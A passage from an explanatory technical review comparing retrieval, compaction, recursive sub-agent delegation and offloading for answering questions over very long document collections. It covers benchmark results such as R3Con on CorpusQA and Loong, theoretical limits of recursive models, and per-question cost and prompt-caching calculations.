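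Sandlund therefore trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on worked demonstrations. For questions where order doesn't matter, the model learned a tree reduce, in which each agent splits its range between two sub-agents until the pieces are small enough to read. Halving a 320,000-token document six times would give 64 pieces of 5,000 tokens. This would take 127 agents, 64 to read the pieces and 63 to divide the work and combine the results. For questions where order matters, the model learned a sequential fold, in which each agent passes its record to the next.

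The demonstrations also teach a rule for items that cross a boundary. An agent is responsible for every item that starts in its range. If the last item is incomplete, the agent keeps reading, 200 tokens at a time, until it reaches the end of that item. If every agent follows this rule, they neither miss an item nor count it twice.

One training question is how many sections of a text have more sentences with a proper noun than without one. A section can span several pieces, so, as with the analyst's audit firms, the root has to instruct every agent below it to return both counts for each section.

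The training documents had at most 14,000 tokens, but Sandlund tested the model on documents of up to 320,000:

| Document length in tokens | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 160,000 | 320,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOLONG-synth, trained model | 0.606 | 0.540 | 0.535 | 0.561 | 0.464 | 0.470 |
| OOLONG-synth, original model with full text | 0.536 | 0.558 | 0.388 | – | – | – |
| RULER, trained model | 0.949 | 0.949 | 0.929 | 0.885 | 0.868 | 0.858 |
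| RULER, common words only | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| RULER, following a variable only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.64 |

At 320,000 tokens, the trained model scored 0.470 on OOLONG-synth, close to the 0.479 that GPT-5.4 scored by reading the whole document. That's impressive for a small model that sees 8,000 tokens at a time, but both scores are low, and they are close mainly because GPT-5.4's score fell so much on longer documents. On the counting questions, the trained model scored only 0.45 even at 10,000 tokens, so many of its mistakes have little to do with length. They probably come from mislabeling individual items.

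The collapse on common words is a merging error, which the model probably learned from the demonstrations. In the training task for frequent words, each agent returns a tally that leaves out the rarer words. This is safe when a document has only a few pieces. But suppose a word occurs three times in each of 64 pieces, or 192 times in total. If each piece has enough filler words that occur four times, every agent drops that word, even though it should rank among the most common overall. A Python program could have avoided this by keeping all the counts.

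Sandlund didn't train on questions from either benchmark and doesn't claim that the model's skills generalise fully. However, the largest group of training problems (880) involves labelling the items in a document and then counting or comparing the labels, as OOLONG-synth does. The experiment is good evidence that a small model can carry out a familiar plan on much longer documents, but it is less informative about whether the model could devise a plan for a new kind of question.

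Sandlund also tried adding reinforcement learning, with another model judging the sub-agents' work, as in *Recursive Agent Optimization*. The results varied widely, and the trained model settled on simpler strategies that lowered its scores. Sandlund suspects the method needs more computation and a fairer way to compare sub-agents.

### A good plan always exists

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) examines what recursion could achieve in principle. Its model has two commands. "Call" pauses the current work and starts a new context containing only a sub-question. "Return" closes that context and passes back only the answer. Paused contexts can stay in storage, so the window only has to hold the active one.

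Let S be the length of the window, which must be at least as long as the input. Ignoring constant factors, the different methods can solve these problems:

| Method | Problems it can solve with a window of length S |
|---|---|
| One continuous chain of reasoning | All that take S steps, and none that take much more than S² |
| Repeated summarising, or recursion to a fixed depth | All that a computer with S units of memory can solve |
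| Recursion to any depth | All that take up to 2 to the power S steps |

In symbols, the last result is

TIME(2^O(S)) ⊆ RM(O(S), ∞, ∞)

The left side is the set of problems a computer can solve in 2^O(S) steps, where O(S) means at most a constant multiple of S. The right side is the set that a recursive model can solve with a window of O(S) tokens and no limit on its depth or running time. Yang and colleagues also prove that a more elaborate harness can't solve a larger class of problems within the same window.

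A program that changes its memory one step at a time illustrates why this works. To find what a memory cell contains after step 1,000, a sub-call makes further sub-calls to find what that cell and its neighbours contained after step 999. Those calls do the same for step 998, and so on back to the input. Each context needs only the input, a step number and a position, and even step one trillion takes only 13 digits to write.

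This plan exists for every problem that a computer can solve, but it doesn't help find a good way to read 300 reports, because someone must already have a program that solves the problem to write the plan down. The plan is also far too slow. If every question leads to three more and the model doesn't save the answers, going back 20 steps takes about 3.5 billion calls.

The theorem also doesn't cover a corpus longer than the window. Yang and colleagues point out that recursion can't make a context shorter than the text a call has to read. Their result that fixed-depth recursion is no more powerful than summarising applies in principle to an RLM of depth 1, but again only when the whole input fits in the window. It therefore doesn't predict how the two methods would compare on 3 million tokens of reports.

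Yang and colleagues supplied the plan themselves, by training a 3-billion-parameter model on records of a standard algorithm solving logic puzzles. The algorithm tries one assumption at a time and goes back when it reaches a contradiction. The model answered 98% of easy puzzles and 95% of medium ones correctly. On hard puzzles, which were longer than any in training, it scored 64%, where guessing would give 50%. Even though it had been taught the right method, the model often went wrong when the search was long.

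*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect that a learned plan will still work on longer inputs. In its experiments, small models learned to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions. Some saw all the previous working, while the recursive models saw only the current sub-problem. On calculations one and a half to two times as long as any in training, the recursive models got 99.6% right and the others 14.2%. On those more than five times as long, the scores were 76.4% and 9.7%.

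The models with everything in context could learn shortcuts, such as copying a value that happened to match the answer in short examples. A recursive model can't copy values that aren't in its context, so it treats a familiar sub-problem the same way however long the whole calculation is. Sandlund's model may have benefited from this too, since a 5,000-token piece looks much the same in a long document as in a short one. But the guarantee that Yang and colleagues prove covers only sub-problems that appeared in training, so it doesn't apply if the analyst's question needs a new kind of sub-call.

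### Models released since mid-2026

Newer models seem to plan better without special training. In the eight-benchmark comparison, the RLM did worse on average than full-window reading with the older Qwen3-30B, but much better with Qwen3.8-27B. Developers have also begun training models to delegate. According to Sandlund, Kimi K2.5 learned through reinforcement learning to call sub-agents, and OpenAI used 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

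Strong models still choose very different plans for the same task. In MExAS, Claude Opus 5.5 usually had sub-agents read the whole collection, while GPT-6-Astra mostly searched it and missed more of the matches.

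## Do the three work better in combination?

Agents like these already combine the three approaches, so retrieval, compaction and offloading may be parts of one system rather than alternatives. When GPT-6-Astra searches a folder, it retrieves passages from an offloaded corpus, and if its context window fills up, Codex compacts the history.

Some researchers treat the three methods as rivals. Zhang and colleagues, for example, argue that compaction rarely works for tasks that need details from throughout a text, and offer the RLM as a better alternative. Others think each method can make up for another's weaknesses. A summary can show an agent where to look, and the original text can supply what the summary left out.

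### Summaries, then a table, then a program

R3Con, the system that found all of Dracula's victims, combines compaction with offloading. *Realize What Matters*, published in September 2026, describes a fixed procedure that would handle the analyst's cash-flow question like this:

1. A model reads each of the 300 reports separately, along with the question, and writes a short summary of what that report contributes. Its instructions forbid it to answer the question at this stage.
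2. The model reads each report again, this time with the other 299 summaries in view, and writes a new summary. It doesn't see its old summary of the same report, which might be incomplete or misleading.
3. The model reads the question and all the summaries, and designs a table or other structure for the facts it needs. This design is the schema.
4. The model reads each report a third time and fills in that company's row.
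5. A coding agent receives the summaries and the finished table, and writes a program to count the companies.

The first two steps can be written as

sₖ⁽ⁱ⁾ = f(q, dₖ, all sⱼ⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ with j ≠ k)

where q is the question, dₖ is the k-th document and sₖ⁽ⁱ⁾ is its summary after round i. Before the first round, all the summaries are empty. A MemAgent update depends only on earlier chunks, whereas here the second summary of a document can depend on every other document. This would solve the Brackley Stores problem. After the first round, Northwick's summary names Brackley Stores as its largest customer, so in the second round the model knows that Brackley Stores' auditor matters, whatever order the reports are in.

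The summaries also help with the schema. One example in R3Con's instructions asks how many companies made a net loss. One filing calls its result "Net loss", another "Net income (loss)" and a third "Distributable income", so the example schema records a signed amount, the label, the unit, the period and the exact line from the filing. The analyst's table could look like this:

| Company | Operations | Financing | Label for financing | Unit |
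|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northwick | 41 | −55 | Net cash used in financing | £ million |
| Brackley Stores | 9,300 | 12,100 | Net cash from financing | £ thousand |

Northwick's report gives the second figure as 55, and a system that ignored the words "used in" would wrongly count the company. The instructions also don't allow columns for totals and comparisons across documents, because the model fills in the table one document at a time and would have to invent those values.

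An RLM could follow much the same plan, but it would have to come up with it, whereas R3Con's designers wrote it in advance.

R3Con builds its summaries and table for one question, so it would have to start again if the analyst's next question needed other facts. The coding agent doesn't receive the original reports, so it can check an odd figure only against the summary and the quoted line. All the summaries also have to fit in one window, but the analyst's 300 reports are unlikely to reach that limit. On CorpusQA, the summaries averaged 0.83% of the original text, which would be about 25,000 tokens for the 300 reports.

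### Nine other systems

The researchers compared R3Con with nine systems on CorpusQA and Loong. Every system except MemAgent used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters that uses about 3 billion of them for each token. MemAgent used its own trained 14-billion-parameter model.

StructRAG did best of the nine on CorpusQA. It chooses a structure that suits the question, such as a table, graph or catalogue, and converts each document into that form separately. It then splits the question into smaller ones, looks up the facts for each, and combines them. Despite its name, it doesn't retrieve passages. CodeAgent keeps the documents in program variables and writes code to inspect them, without sub-calls. LinearRAG retrieves passages through a graph of the entities they mention.

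Loong has four types of question. Locating questions involve finding evidence in one document among similar ones, and comparison questions involve comparing values from several. Chain questions involve following linked facts or a sequence of events, and clustering questions involve sorting the evidence into groups. The texts ranged from 50,000 to 250,000 tokens. All scores are percentages.

| System | CorpusQA | Loong, all | Locating | Comparison | Chain | Clustering |
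|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3Con | 70.6 | 37.4 | 66.0 | 50.0 | 33.7 | 23.3 |
| StructRAG | 50.8 | 23.7 | 44.2 | 30.8 | 24.8 | 12.2 |
| ReadAgent | 37.2 | 24.5 | 60.1 | 33.8 | 18.5 | 10.7 |
| RLM | 27.4 | 29.0 | 61.1 | 45.2 | 19.7 | 15.3 |
| CodeAgent | 23.7 | 29.0 | 63.5 | 45.3 | 22.8 | 12.9 |
| RAPTOR | 12.1 | 12.1 | 51.3 | 16.3 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| HippoRAG2 | 10.9 | 10.1 | 46.7 | 13.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
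| A-RAG | 10.3 | 9.6 | 35.0 | 14.6 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| LinearRAG | 9.4 | 6.0 | 32.5 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| MemAgent | 7.9 | 13.6 | 42.1 | 35.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

R3Con's 20-point lead on CorpusQA is far too large to be due to chance. On Loong, its lead is clearest on chain and clustering questions, which require combining evidence. Reading every document three times gains very little on locating questions, where the answer is in one document. R3Con led CodeAgent by only 2.5 points on these, which is within the margin of error.

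The averages also hide differences between subjects. R3Con led StructRAG by 27 points on CorpusQA's financial reports but by only 3 on its property documents, where R3Con scored 41.3%. Lu and colleagues had found the property documents hardest at this length. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 38.3% on them when given all the documents, so the documents or questions themselves may be difficult. On Loong's legal cases, R3Con and CodeAgent both scored 24.3%.

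### Which parts of R3Con matter

The researchers removed the summaries and the table in turn. They also replaced the final coding agent with a model that reads the summaries and table and answers directly.

| Version | CorpusQA | Loong |
|---|---|---|
| Full R3Con | 70.6 | 37.4 |
| Without the summaries | 52.6 | 24.0 |
| Without the table | 63.2 | 33.0 |
| With a direct answer instead of a coding agent | 65.4 | 40.2 |

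Compaction contributes the most to R3Con's performance. Without the summaries, R3Con is similar to StructRAG and scores about the same. With the summaries but no table, it still beats StructRAG by 12 points on CorpusQA. The summaries and the table each add something the other lacks, which is fairly good evidence that they work better together.

Whether code helps depends on the benchmark. It raised the score by 5 points on CorpusQA, where many questions need arithmetic over many rows, and lowered it by almost 3 on Loong. The extracted data had a median length of 2,919 tokens on CorpusQA and 362 on Loong. A model can easily read 362 tokens, so a program is of little use there.

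The second round of summaries is harder to justify, because accuracy was about the same with one round as with two. A third round brought no consistent gain. In the first round the model sees each document alone, so most of the benefit can't come from the paper's central idea of rereading documents in light of the others. Even with one round, the model has every summary in view when it designs the schema and fills in the table, which may be enough to make most of the connections. A second round can still help with some questions. In the *Dracula* example, the first-round summary of the ship's log described the captain as alive, and the second recorded his death.

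### Why the scores conflict with earlier ones

Two of these results seem surprising given earlier ones. The RLM outperformed most of the other methods when it used GPT-5, but here it scored well below StructRAG and ReadAgent on CorpusQA. MemAgent scored 7.9%, although a memory agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 45.0%.

The length of the corpus doesn't explain MemAgent's low score. According to its appendix, *Realize What Matters* used CorpusQA's 1-million-token set for the comparison because testing nine systems on the larger sets would have cost too much. Gemini's 45.0% comes from the same set. The two papers used different models to grade the answers, which could shift the scores a little but is unlikely to account for a 37-point gap.

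The most likely cause is the model. MemAgent's small 2024 model had trained mainly on linking a few facts, so it had little practice at keeping track of figures from dozens of documents. Memory size may matter too, but Lu and colleagues don't state how much memory they gave Gemini. They list MemAgent-14B among the systems they evaluated but report no score for it, so nobody has compared the two models under the same conditions.

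Several other kinds of system also have results on the 1-million-token set with more than one model:

| Kind of system | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Memory agent | 7.9 (MemAgent-14B) | 45.0 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Full-window reading | 11.6 (MiniMax-M1) | 50.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Coding agent | 23.7 (CodeAgent with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B) | 70 (Claude Code with Sonnet 5) |
| StructRAG | 29.8 (Qwen3.5-4B) | 50.8 (Qwen3.5-35B-A3B) |
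| R3Con | 49.2 (Qwen3.5-4B) | 70.6 (Qwen3.5-35B-A3B) |
| Retrieval | 10.3 (A-RAG with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B) | 17.4 (basic retrieval with Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of method. Memory agents, full-window reading and coding agents each differ by 37 points or more between the two columns, although the two coding agents also have different harnesses. Retrieval scored below 20% both times, so its weakness on this benchmark doesn't depend on one group's choice of model, but neither test included a search agent with a strong model. R3Con does unusually well with small models. With a 4-billion-parameter model, it came within two points of Gemini 2.5 Pro reading the whole corpus, probably because the fixed plan leaves the model only short, simple tasks.

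An RLM has to write its own plan, so a weak model hurts it more. Its results were less impressive with Qwen3-Coder than with GPT-5, and in this test the root and the sub-calls all used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. In the later eight-benchmark comparison, an RLM with the newer Qwen3.8-27B scored 48.4% on CorpusQA, 21 points more than here, though the texts in that comparison were about half as long on average. The RLM and CodeAgent scored similarly on both benchmarks in this test, so sub-calls evidently added little with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

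The tasks also differ. An RLM can run the same simple query on each of OOLONG's short items, but CorpusQA's documents are long and may label and scale the same figure differently. A root model that has read only a few of them could easily give its sub-calls the wrong query. R3Con avoids this by summarising every document before it designs the table.

The RLM's baselines were also different. The GPT-5 comparison left out StructRAG and ReadAgent. It included Claude Code, but with Claude Opus 4.1 as the model. With the text in files, Claude Code scored 62.0 on CodeQA, 84.0 on BrowseComp-Plus, 48.0 on OOLONG and 6.5 on OOLONG-Pairs. Zhang and colleagues report that the RLM beat it by a median of 13% in relative terms, but this figure reflects the difference in models as well as methods.

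### A strong model with a folder of files

The R3Con paper also tests the simplest alternative, putting the documents in a folder and asking Claude Code the question. Web search was off because the source documents are public. On CorpusQA, Claude Code scored 67% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 70% with Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 71% for R3Con.

The difference between 70% and 71% is about three questions, so the two are tied, though R3Con cost roughly a quarter as much. Anyone with access to a strong model may not need a special procedure for questions like these. Sonnet 5 isn't Anthropic's strongest model, so a stronger one could well do better. Claude Code can search, write programs and start sub-agents, so its score suggests that a good model can choose a workable combination of approaches, but doesn't show that one approach is enough by itself.

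The researchers were testing their own system, and some of their choices probably favoured it. To keep costs down, they enlarged RAPTOR's chunks from 100 to about 2,000 tokens and ReadAgent's pages on CorpusQA from about 600 to 6,000 words. They also had HippoRAG2 extract its graph from chunks of about 8,000 tokens. These changes may have lowered the scores of all three. But they also raised CodeAgent's limit on CorpusQA from 20 steps to 60 after seeing that it often ran out of steps.

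R3Con's instructions also include the worked example about net losses, which uses quarterly company filings. CorpusQA's financial questions require much the same information from the same kind of document, and R3Con's lead was largest on those questions. The example may have given R3Con an advantage over the other systems.

The comparison also leaves out a baseline where the model reads the full text in its context window. Loong's texts would fit in many modern windows, so this baseline would have been easy to add. Without it, we can't tell from the Loong results whether a combination works better than reading the full text.

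### Summaries as a guide to the files

R3Con's last step uses only summaries and extracted facts. *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentRunbook-C, a system built to answer questions about web agents' past work. Its agent can still open the original files and uses summaries as a guide to them.

Their benchmark has 451 questions about customised versions of a shopping site, a forum and a business-software site. Some cover page layouts or the steps of a common task, while others contain a false assumption that the model should notice. The histories contain either 100 or about 500 recorded tasks, totalling 25 million or 115 million tokens. Each memory system must find the evidence and pass at most 200,000 tokens of it to Qwen3.5-9B, which writes the answer.

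AgentRunbook-C stores each recorded task as files and has Codex, running GPT-5.4-mini, look through them. It also gives Codex instructions for gathering evidence, a script for viewing or searching part of a record, and two manifests (lists summarising every record). Codex uses the manifests to choose likely records, then opens those records and selects the exact steps to pass on. AgentRunbook-R, the retrieval version, searches three indexes, one each for the original pages, descriptions of what changed after each action, and notes on procedures and pitfalls.

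| System | 25 million tokens | 115 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Basic retrieval | 42.8 | 38.1 |
| Basic retrieval with notes | 51.0 | 45.9 |
| AgentRunbook-R | 58.6 | 57.0 |
| Codex with the files alone | 69.9 | 68.7 |
| AgentRunbook-C | 74.9 | 70.1 |
| AgentRunbook-C without the manifests | 74.7 | 68.1 |
| AgentRunbook-C without the instructions | 70.1 | 64.1 |
| AgentRunbook-C without the script | 71.4 | 71.8 |

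Codex with the files alone did nearly as well as AgentRunbook-C. AgentRunbook-C's 5-point lead on the smaller histories is statistically significant, but its lead of about six questions on the larger ones is not. The instructions helped most. The manifests hardly changed accuracy on the smaller histories, but they cut the average time per question from 155 seconds to 108, and from 212 to 140 on the larger ones. A summary can be useful as an index even when it barely improves accuracy.

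The gap between retrieval and the coding agents is harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues used Qwen3.5-9B to run AgentRunbook-R's searches and the stronger GPT-5.4-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, to run Codex. Some of the 16-point gap on the smaller histories could come from the difference in models.

Answering a question also required only 1.4 recorded tasks on average, and never more than five. The benchmark is therefore a good test of finding a few facts in a vast history, as in the question about Northwick's auditor, but not of counting facts across a corpus. Finding those few facts is still a problem here. When Codex received only the records that contained the answer, it correctly answered 89.7% of the questions without false assumptions.

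### A full record behind a compacted window

*PRO-LONG* (July 2026) tests a way to make compaction safer. Its harness adds every observation, action and result, unsummarised, to a log file. The agent's window can still be compacted, but the agent can search the log with code.

The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 puzzle games whose rules the player must work out. The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how few actions it needs compared with people. Codex running GPT-5.5 scored 41.2% with the log and 24.0% without it. Across the models tested, the log raised scores by an average of 18.0 points. The agent without a log could still save its own notes, so a full record was much more useful than what the agent chose to write down.

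The researchers then made Codex compact its history at 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000. The agent without a log did worse each time they lowered the threshold. The agent with the log scored 44.3% at the lowest setting, slightly more than before but within the margin of error. Kimi K3 showed the same pattern when they lowered its threshold from 1 million tokens to 100,000. They ran each lower setting only once, but both models' results suggest that heavy compaction does little harm when the agent can recover the details.

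The agent has to be able to search the record, though. These are GPT-5.5's scores with the log as the researchers added tools:

| Tools | Score |
|---|---|
| Reading files | 23.1 |
| Reading and text search | 27.2 |
| Reading, text search and Python | 38.3 |
| All of these, plus writing and editing files | 41.2 |

An agent that had the log but could only read files did no better than one with no log and all the other tools. Some logs exceeded 320,000 lines, far more than the agent could read directly. Python helped most because the agent could use it to test an idea against the whole history. In one game, the agent wrote a program to replay its recorded moves under the rules it had guessed, compared the predicted boards with the real ones, and corrected a rule. This method handles late relevance well, since an old move can become evidence for a rule that the agent thinks of much later.

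The log helped little in games where the current board showed nearly everything the agent needed, but it raised GPT-5.5's average from 34.2% to 100% in one game that required longer planning. The pattern was similar in NetHack, a dungeon game in which death ends the attempt. GPT-5.6 played five attempts in a row and kept its log throughout. The log made only a modest difference on the first attempt, when there was little history to search, but after five attempts the agent's best score averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it.

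These logs record game boards in a fixed format that a program can parse exactly. Annual reports are much less regular, so searching them with code would probably work less well, and the analyst would still need a model to read many of the passages.

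## What each approach costs in money and time

The three approaches differ greatly in how much text they pay a model to read. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At that rate, one pass over the analyst's 300 reports, or 3 million tokens, costs $24 for input alone. Retrieval avoids that pass, a memory agent repeats it for every question, and an offloading system may need it only once.

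### One question and a thousand questions

Suppose a retrieval system passes Fable 5.2 about 100 chunks (25,000 tokens) per question, and the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning and answer. The input costs $0.20 and the output $0.04. The figures below leave out the one-time cost of indexing the reports, because a keyword index needs no language model and embedding models are cheap.

At each of its 600 steps, a memory agent like MemAgent would read 5,000 tokens of new text and a 1,000-token memory, then write a new memory of the same size. The total would be 3.6 million input tokens ($28.80) and 600,000 output tokens ($24), so rewriting the memory accounts for nearly half the cost. For the cash-flow question, a 30-token tally would be enough memory, and using one would cut the total to about $25 if the model didn't reason before each update. Reading 50,000 tokens at a time would save almost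 as much, but longer chunks increase the risk of context rot.

An offloading system can give each report to a sub-call and ask for 100 tokens of figures. Reading the reports costs $24 and writing the replies costs $1.20. A program then puts the figures in a table. If the root model reads 5,000 tokens and writes 1,000 to query the table, each question adds $0.08.

Compaction can also reuse the same summaries for different questions if, like ReadAgent, it writes them without tailoring them to a particular question. Summaries totalling 150,000 tokens, or 5% of the corpus, would cost $30 to produce and, if the model didn't reread any original pages, $1.24 per question to use.

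| Approach | 1 question | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | $0.24 | $240 |
| Full-window reading, in four calls | $24.16 | $24,160 |
| Offloading, one table for every question | $25.28 | $105 |
| Offloading, a new reading for every question | $25.28 | $25,280 |
| General summaries | $31.24 | $1,270 |
| Memory agent | $52.80 | $52,800 |

For one question, retrieval costs about a hundredth as much as any other approach. But each answer from the table costs $0.16 less than one from retrieval, so the table, which costs $25.20 to build, is cheaper overall from the 158th question.

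This assumes that the first reading captured everything the later questions need. If the analyst asks about something that isn't in the table, the system has to reread the corpus, which costs another $25.20. Over 1,000 questions, this approach costs less than retrieval only if the system reads the whole corpus at most six times.

Retrieval would cost only $0.24 on the cash-flow question but would probably give a wrong answer, so the analyst's realistic options cost $24 or more.

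A cheaper model can do some of the reading. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), a price list from 31 August, puts Claude Sonnet 5 at a quarter of Fable 5.2's current price and Claude Haiku 4.5 at an eighth. With Sonnet 5 handling the sub-calls, the table would cost $6.30 and pay for itself at the 40th question. Using a cheaper model suits offloading well because copying two figures from a report is much easier than planning the search, but a weaker model may misread more of the figures.

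### Spreading preparation over many questions

Shen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The Efficiency Frontier*, turn this reasoning into a formula:

effective tokens = T₂ + T₁ / N

T₁ is the number of tokens needed to prepare a text, T₂ is the number needed to answer one question, and N is the number of questions that share the preparation. They then score each method by

w · F1 − (1 − w) · log(effective tokens)

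where F1 measures accuracy and w, between 0 and 1, is the weight a developer puts on it. Because of the logarithm, going from 500 tokens to 1,000 lowers the score as much as going from 5,000 to 10,000.

They tested GPT-5.4 mini on 5,000 HotpotQA questions. The table shows the best method at three levels of accuracy:

| F1 | One question per text | 100 questions per text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | Keyword retrieval, 566 tokens | Compressed text, 424 tokens |
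| About 0.80 | Full text, 1,308 tokens | Compressed text, 584 tokens |
| 0.82 and above | Full text | Full text |

Reusing the compressed text therefore shifts the advantage from retrieval to compaction, which then saves about 25% at the lower level of accuracy and more than 50% at the middle one. If compressing a text takes about 1,700 tokens (1,300 to read it and 400 to write the shorter version), compaction would gain the advantage over retrieval at roughly 11 questions per text.

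These texts are much shorter than 300 annual reports. HotpotQA also has only one question per text, so the figure for 100 uses is calculated, and the study doesn't show that one compressed text could answer 100 different questions equally well. Yao and colleagues' experiments with hidden questions suggest that this would depend heavily on how the model shortened the text. The formula also counts tokens, not dollars. Fable 5.2's output tokens cost five times as much as its input tokens, and compaction produces more output than retrieval does, so the saving in money would probably be smaller than the saving in tokens.

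Preparation can also pay off sooner when a cheap model does it for an expensive one. *Rethinking Retrieval in the Long-Context Era* (2026) builds a tree over each document before retrieval and calculates how much more the answering model's tokens must cost for this to save money. If preparation takes 5,000 tokens per question and saves the answering model 2,500, it saves money only when the answering model's tokens cost more than twice as much as the preparing model's. When Haiku 4.5 prepares the text for Fable 5.2, the answering model's tokens cost eight times as much.

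### What prompt caching changes

When several prompts begin with exactly the same text, prompt caching lets a provider store its work on that text and reuse it. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens to read cached text with Fable 5.2, a fortieth of the normal input price. On the August price list, storing text costs 1.25 times the normal input price for a five-minute cache and twice the normal price for a one-hour cache. If Fable 5.2 follows the same pattern, storing the analyst's corpus in a five-minute cache would cost $30.

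The next table assumes that the questions arrive quickly enough to keep the five-minute cache active:

| Approach, for 1,000 questions | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| General summaries | $1,270 | about $100 |
| Full-window reading | $24,160 | about $790 |
| Offloading, a new reading for every question | $25,280 | about $1,910 |
| Memory agent | $52,800 | about $29,400 |

The cost of retrieval falls very little, because it selects different passages for each question. The cost of full-window reading falls the most, to about a thirtieth of what it was, but is still about three times that of retrieval. General summaries drop from five times the cost of retrieval to less than half of it, about the same as the offloaded table.

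Caching also makes rereading the reports much cheaper. An offloading system that puts each report at the start of the prompt could extract new figures from all 300 for $1.80. Over 1,000 questions, it could reread them all 71 times after the first reading and still cost less than retrieval, compared with five times without caching.

Caching saves the memory agent much less, because it still has to write 600 memories for every question. A developer would also have to place the chunk ahead of the question and the memory in the prompt, because the question and the memory change. If each step takes 10 seconds, the agent needs 100 minutes to read the corpus, so even a one-hour cache would expire before the next question reached the same chunk. The saving in the table therefore requires many questions to run in parallel.

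If a corpus fits in the window, caching can remove retrieval's price advantage, depending on the provider. With Fable 5.2, rereading a million cached tokens costs $0.20, the same as reading 25,000 new ones. OpenAI charges $1 per million cached tokens for GPT-6 Astra and $10 per million new ones, and doubles both rates for prompts longer than 272,000 tokens. Rereading a million cached tokens therefore costs $2, eight times as much as reading 25,000 new ones. The higher rate for long prompts also favours offloading, because reading the 300 reports costs $30 in separate calls and $60 in four large ones.

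### How long the analyst waits

A memory agent must run its 600 steps in order, while the 300 sub-calls used in offloading can all run at once. In one log that Zhang and colleagues print, eight sub-calls to Qwen3-Coder took 77 seconds in total, or about 10 seconds each. At that speed, the memory agent would take 100 minutes. The sub-calls would take 50 minutes one after another, or about 10 seconds in parallel if the provider accepted that many requests at once.

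Independent calls can also use Anthropic's batch service, which halves the price of work that can wait. A memory agent would have to submit a new batch for every step.

In the small CorpusQA comparison, Lu and colleagues measured the average number of minutes per question. The models' times are for Qwen3-30B:

| Size of corpus | 128,000 | 1 million | 4 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
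| Memory agent | 1.4 | 69.7 | 323.5 | 789.3 |
| Full-window reading | 2.1 | 120.7 | – | – |
| Human expert | 17.8 | 31.9 | – | – |

The memory agent took more than 13 hours at the largest size and still got most of the questions wrong. From the first size to the second, the text grew tenfold but the time rose about fiftyfold, from 1.4 to 69.7 minutes, so something other than length must have changed too. From the second size to the fourth, the average text became 8.7 times as long and the time 11.3 times as long, close to the proportional growth expected.

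At 1 million tokens, the memory agent was faster than full-window reading. The human expert was faster than both but gave up or ran out of time on a third of the questions. These times come from one model and 12 questions at each input length, and a commercial service could be much faster.

### What the recursive language model experiments cost

Zhang and colleagues also recorded the average cost per question on their four tasks. These are the figures with GPT-5:

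| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-window reading | $0.13 | – | $0.14 | $0.16 |
| Code agent with keyword search | $0.06 | $0.71 | $0.61 | $0.75 |
| Compaction agent | $1.31 | $0.57 | $0.13 | $0.13 |
| RLM without sub-calls | $0.18 | $0.44 | $0.37 | $0.69 |
| RLM with sub-calls | $0.11 | $0.99 | $0.43 | $0.33 |

On BrowseComp-Plus, the RLM cost the most per question but also answered the most questions correctly. Dividing each cost per question by the share of correct answers gives $1.39 per correct answer for the search agent, $1.08 for the RLM and $0.81 for compaction. The RLM without sub-calls cost the least per correct answer, at $0.50, because it was nearly as accurate as the full version and cost less than half as much per question.

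Compaction looks cheap here because the much smaller GPT-5-nano did the summarising. When Qwen3-Coder both summarised and answered, compaction cost $8.98 per question, compared with $0.84 for the RLM. A compaction agent has to read all 6 to 11 million tokens, so its cost depends heavily on the price of the model that reads them, while the RLM can skip most of the text. Zhang and colleagues estimate that having GPT-5-mini read everything once would cost $1.50 to $2.75, well above the RLM's average.

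On OOLONG, where the model can't skip anything, the RLM cost three times as much as full-window reading.

Keeping text out of the prompt can save money even when the text fits in the context window. With Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Code cost $3.43 per OOLONG question when the text was in the prompt and $0.98 when it was in a file. On OOLONG-Pairs, the cost fell from $6.75 to $2.99. This is probably because an agent sends its whole history to the model at every turn, so the user pays for a long prompt many times.

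### Why a typical run costs less than the average

On BrowseComp-Plus, the RLM costs $0.99 on average, with a standard deviation of $1.22, while compaction averages $0.57, with a standard deviation of $0.10. A compaction agent reads about the same amount every time. An RLM controls how much it reads and when it stops, so a few runs become very expensive.

Suppose nine runs in ten cost $0.58 and the tenth costs $4.65. The mean is then $0.99 and the standard deviation $1.22, as in the experiment, but the median is $0.58. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared RLM runs with full-window reading. The median RLM run was cheaper, but the mean was higher because the model had trouble finding an answer in some runs.

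In its failed run on OOLONG-Pairs, Qwen3-Coder kept rebuilding a list it already had. The run cost $1.12, most of which probably paid for this repeated work.

Running times have a long tail too, mainly because the RLM in these experiments made its sub-calls one at a time. Parallel calls would shorten the wait but wouldn't reduce the number of tokens. A developer can limit both the wait and the number of tokens by capping time or spending, but the cap may stop a run that was about to succeed. A budget for 1,000 questions should be based on the mean cost, since some of those questions will lead to expensive runs.

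### A cheap model that reads everything three times

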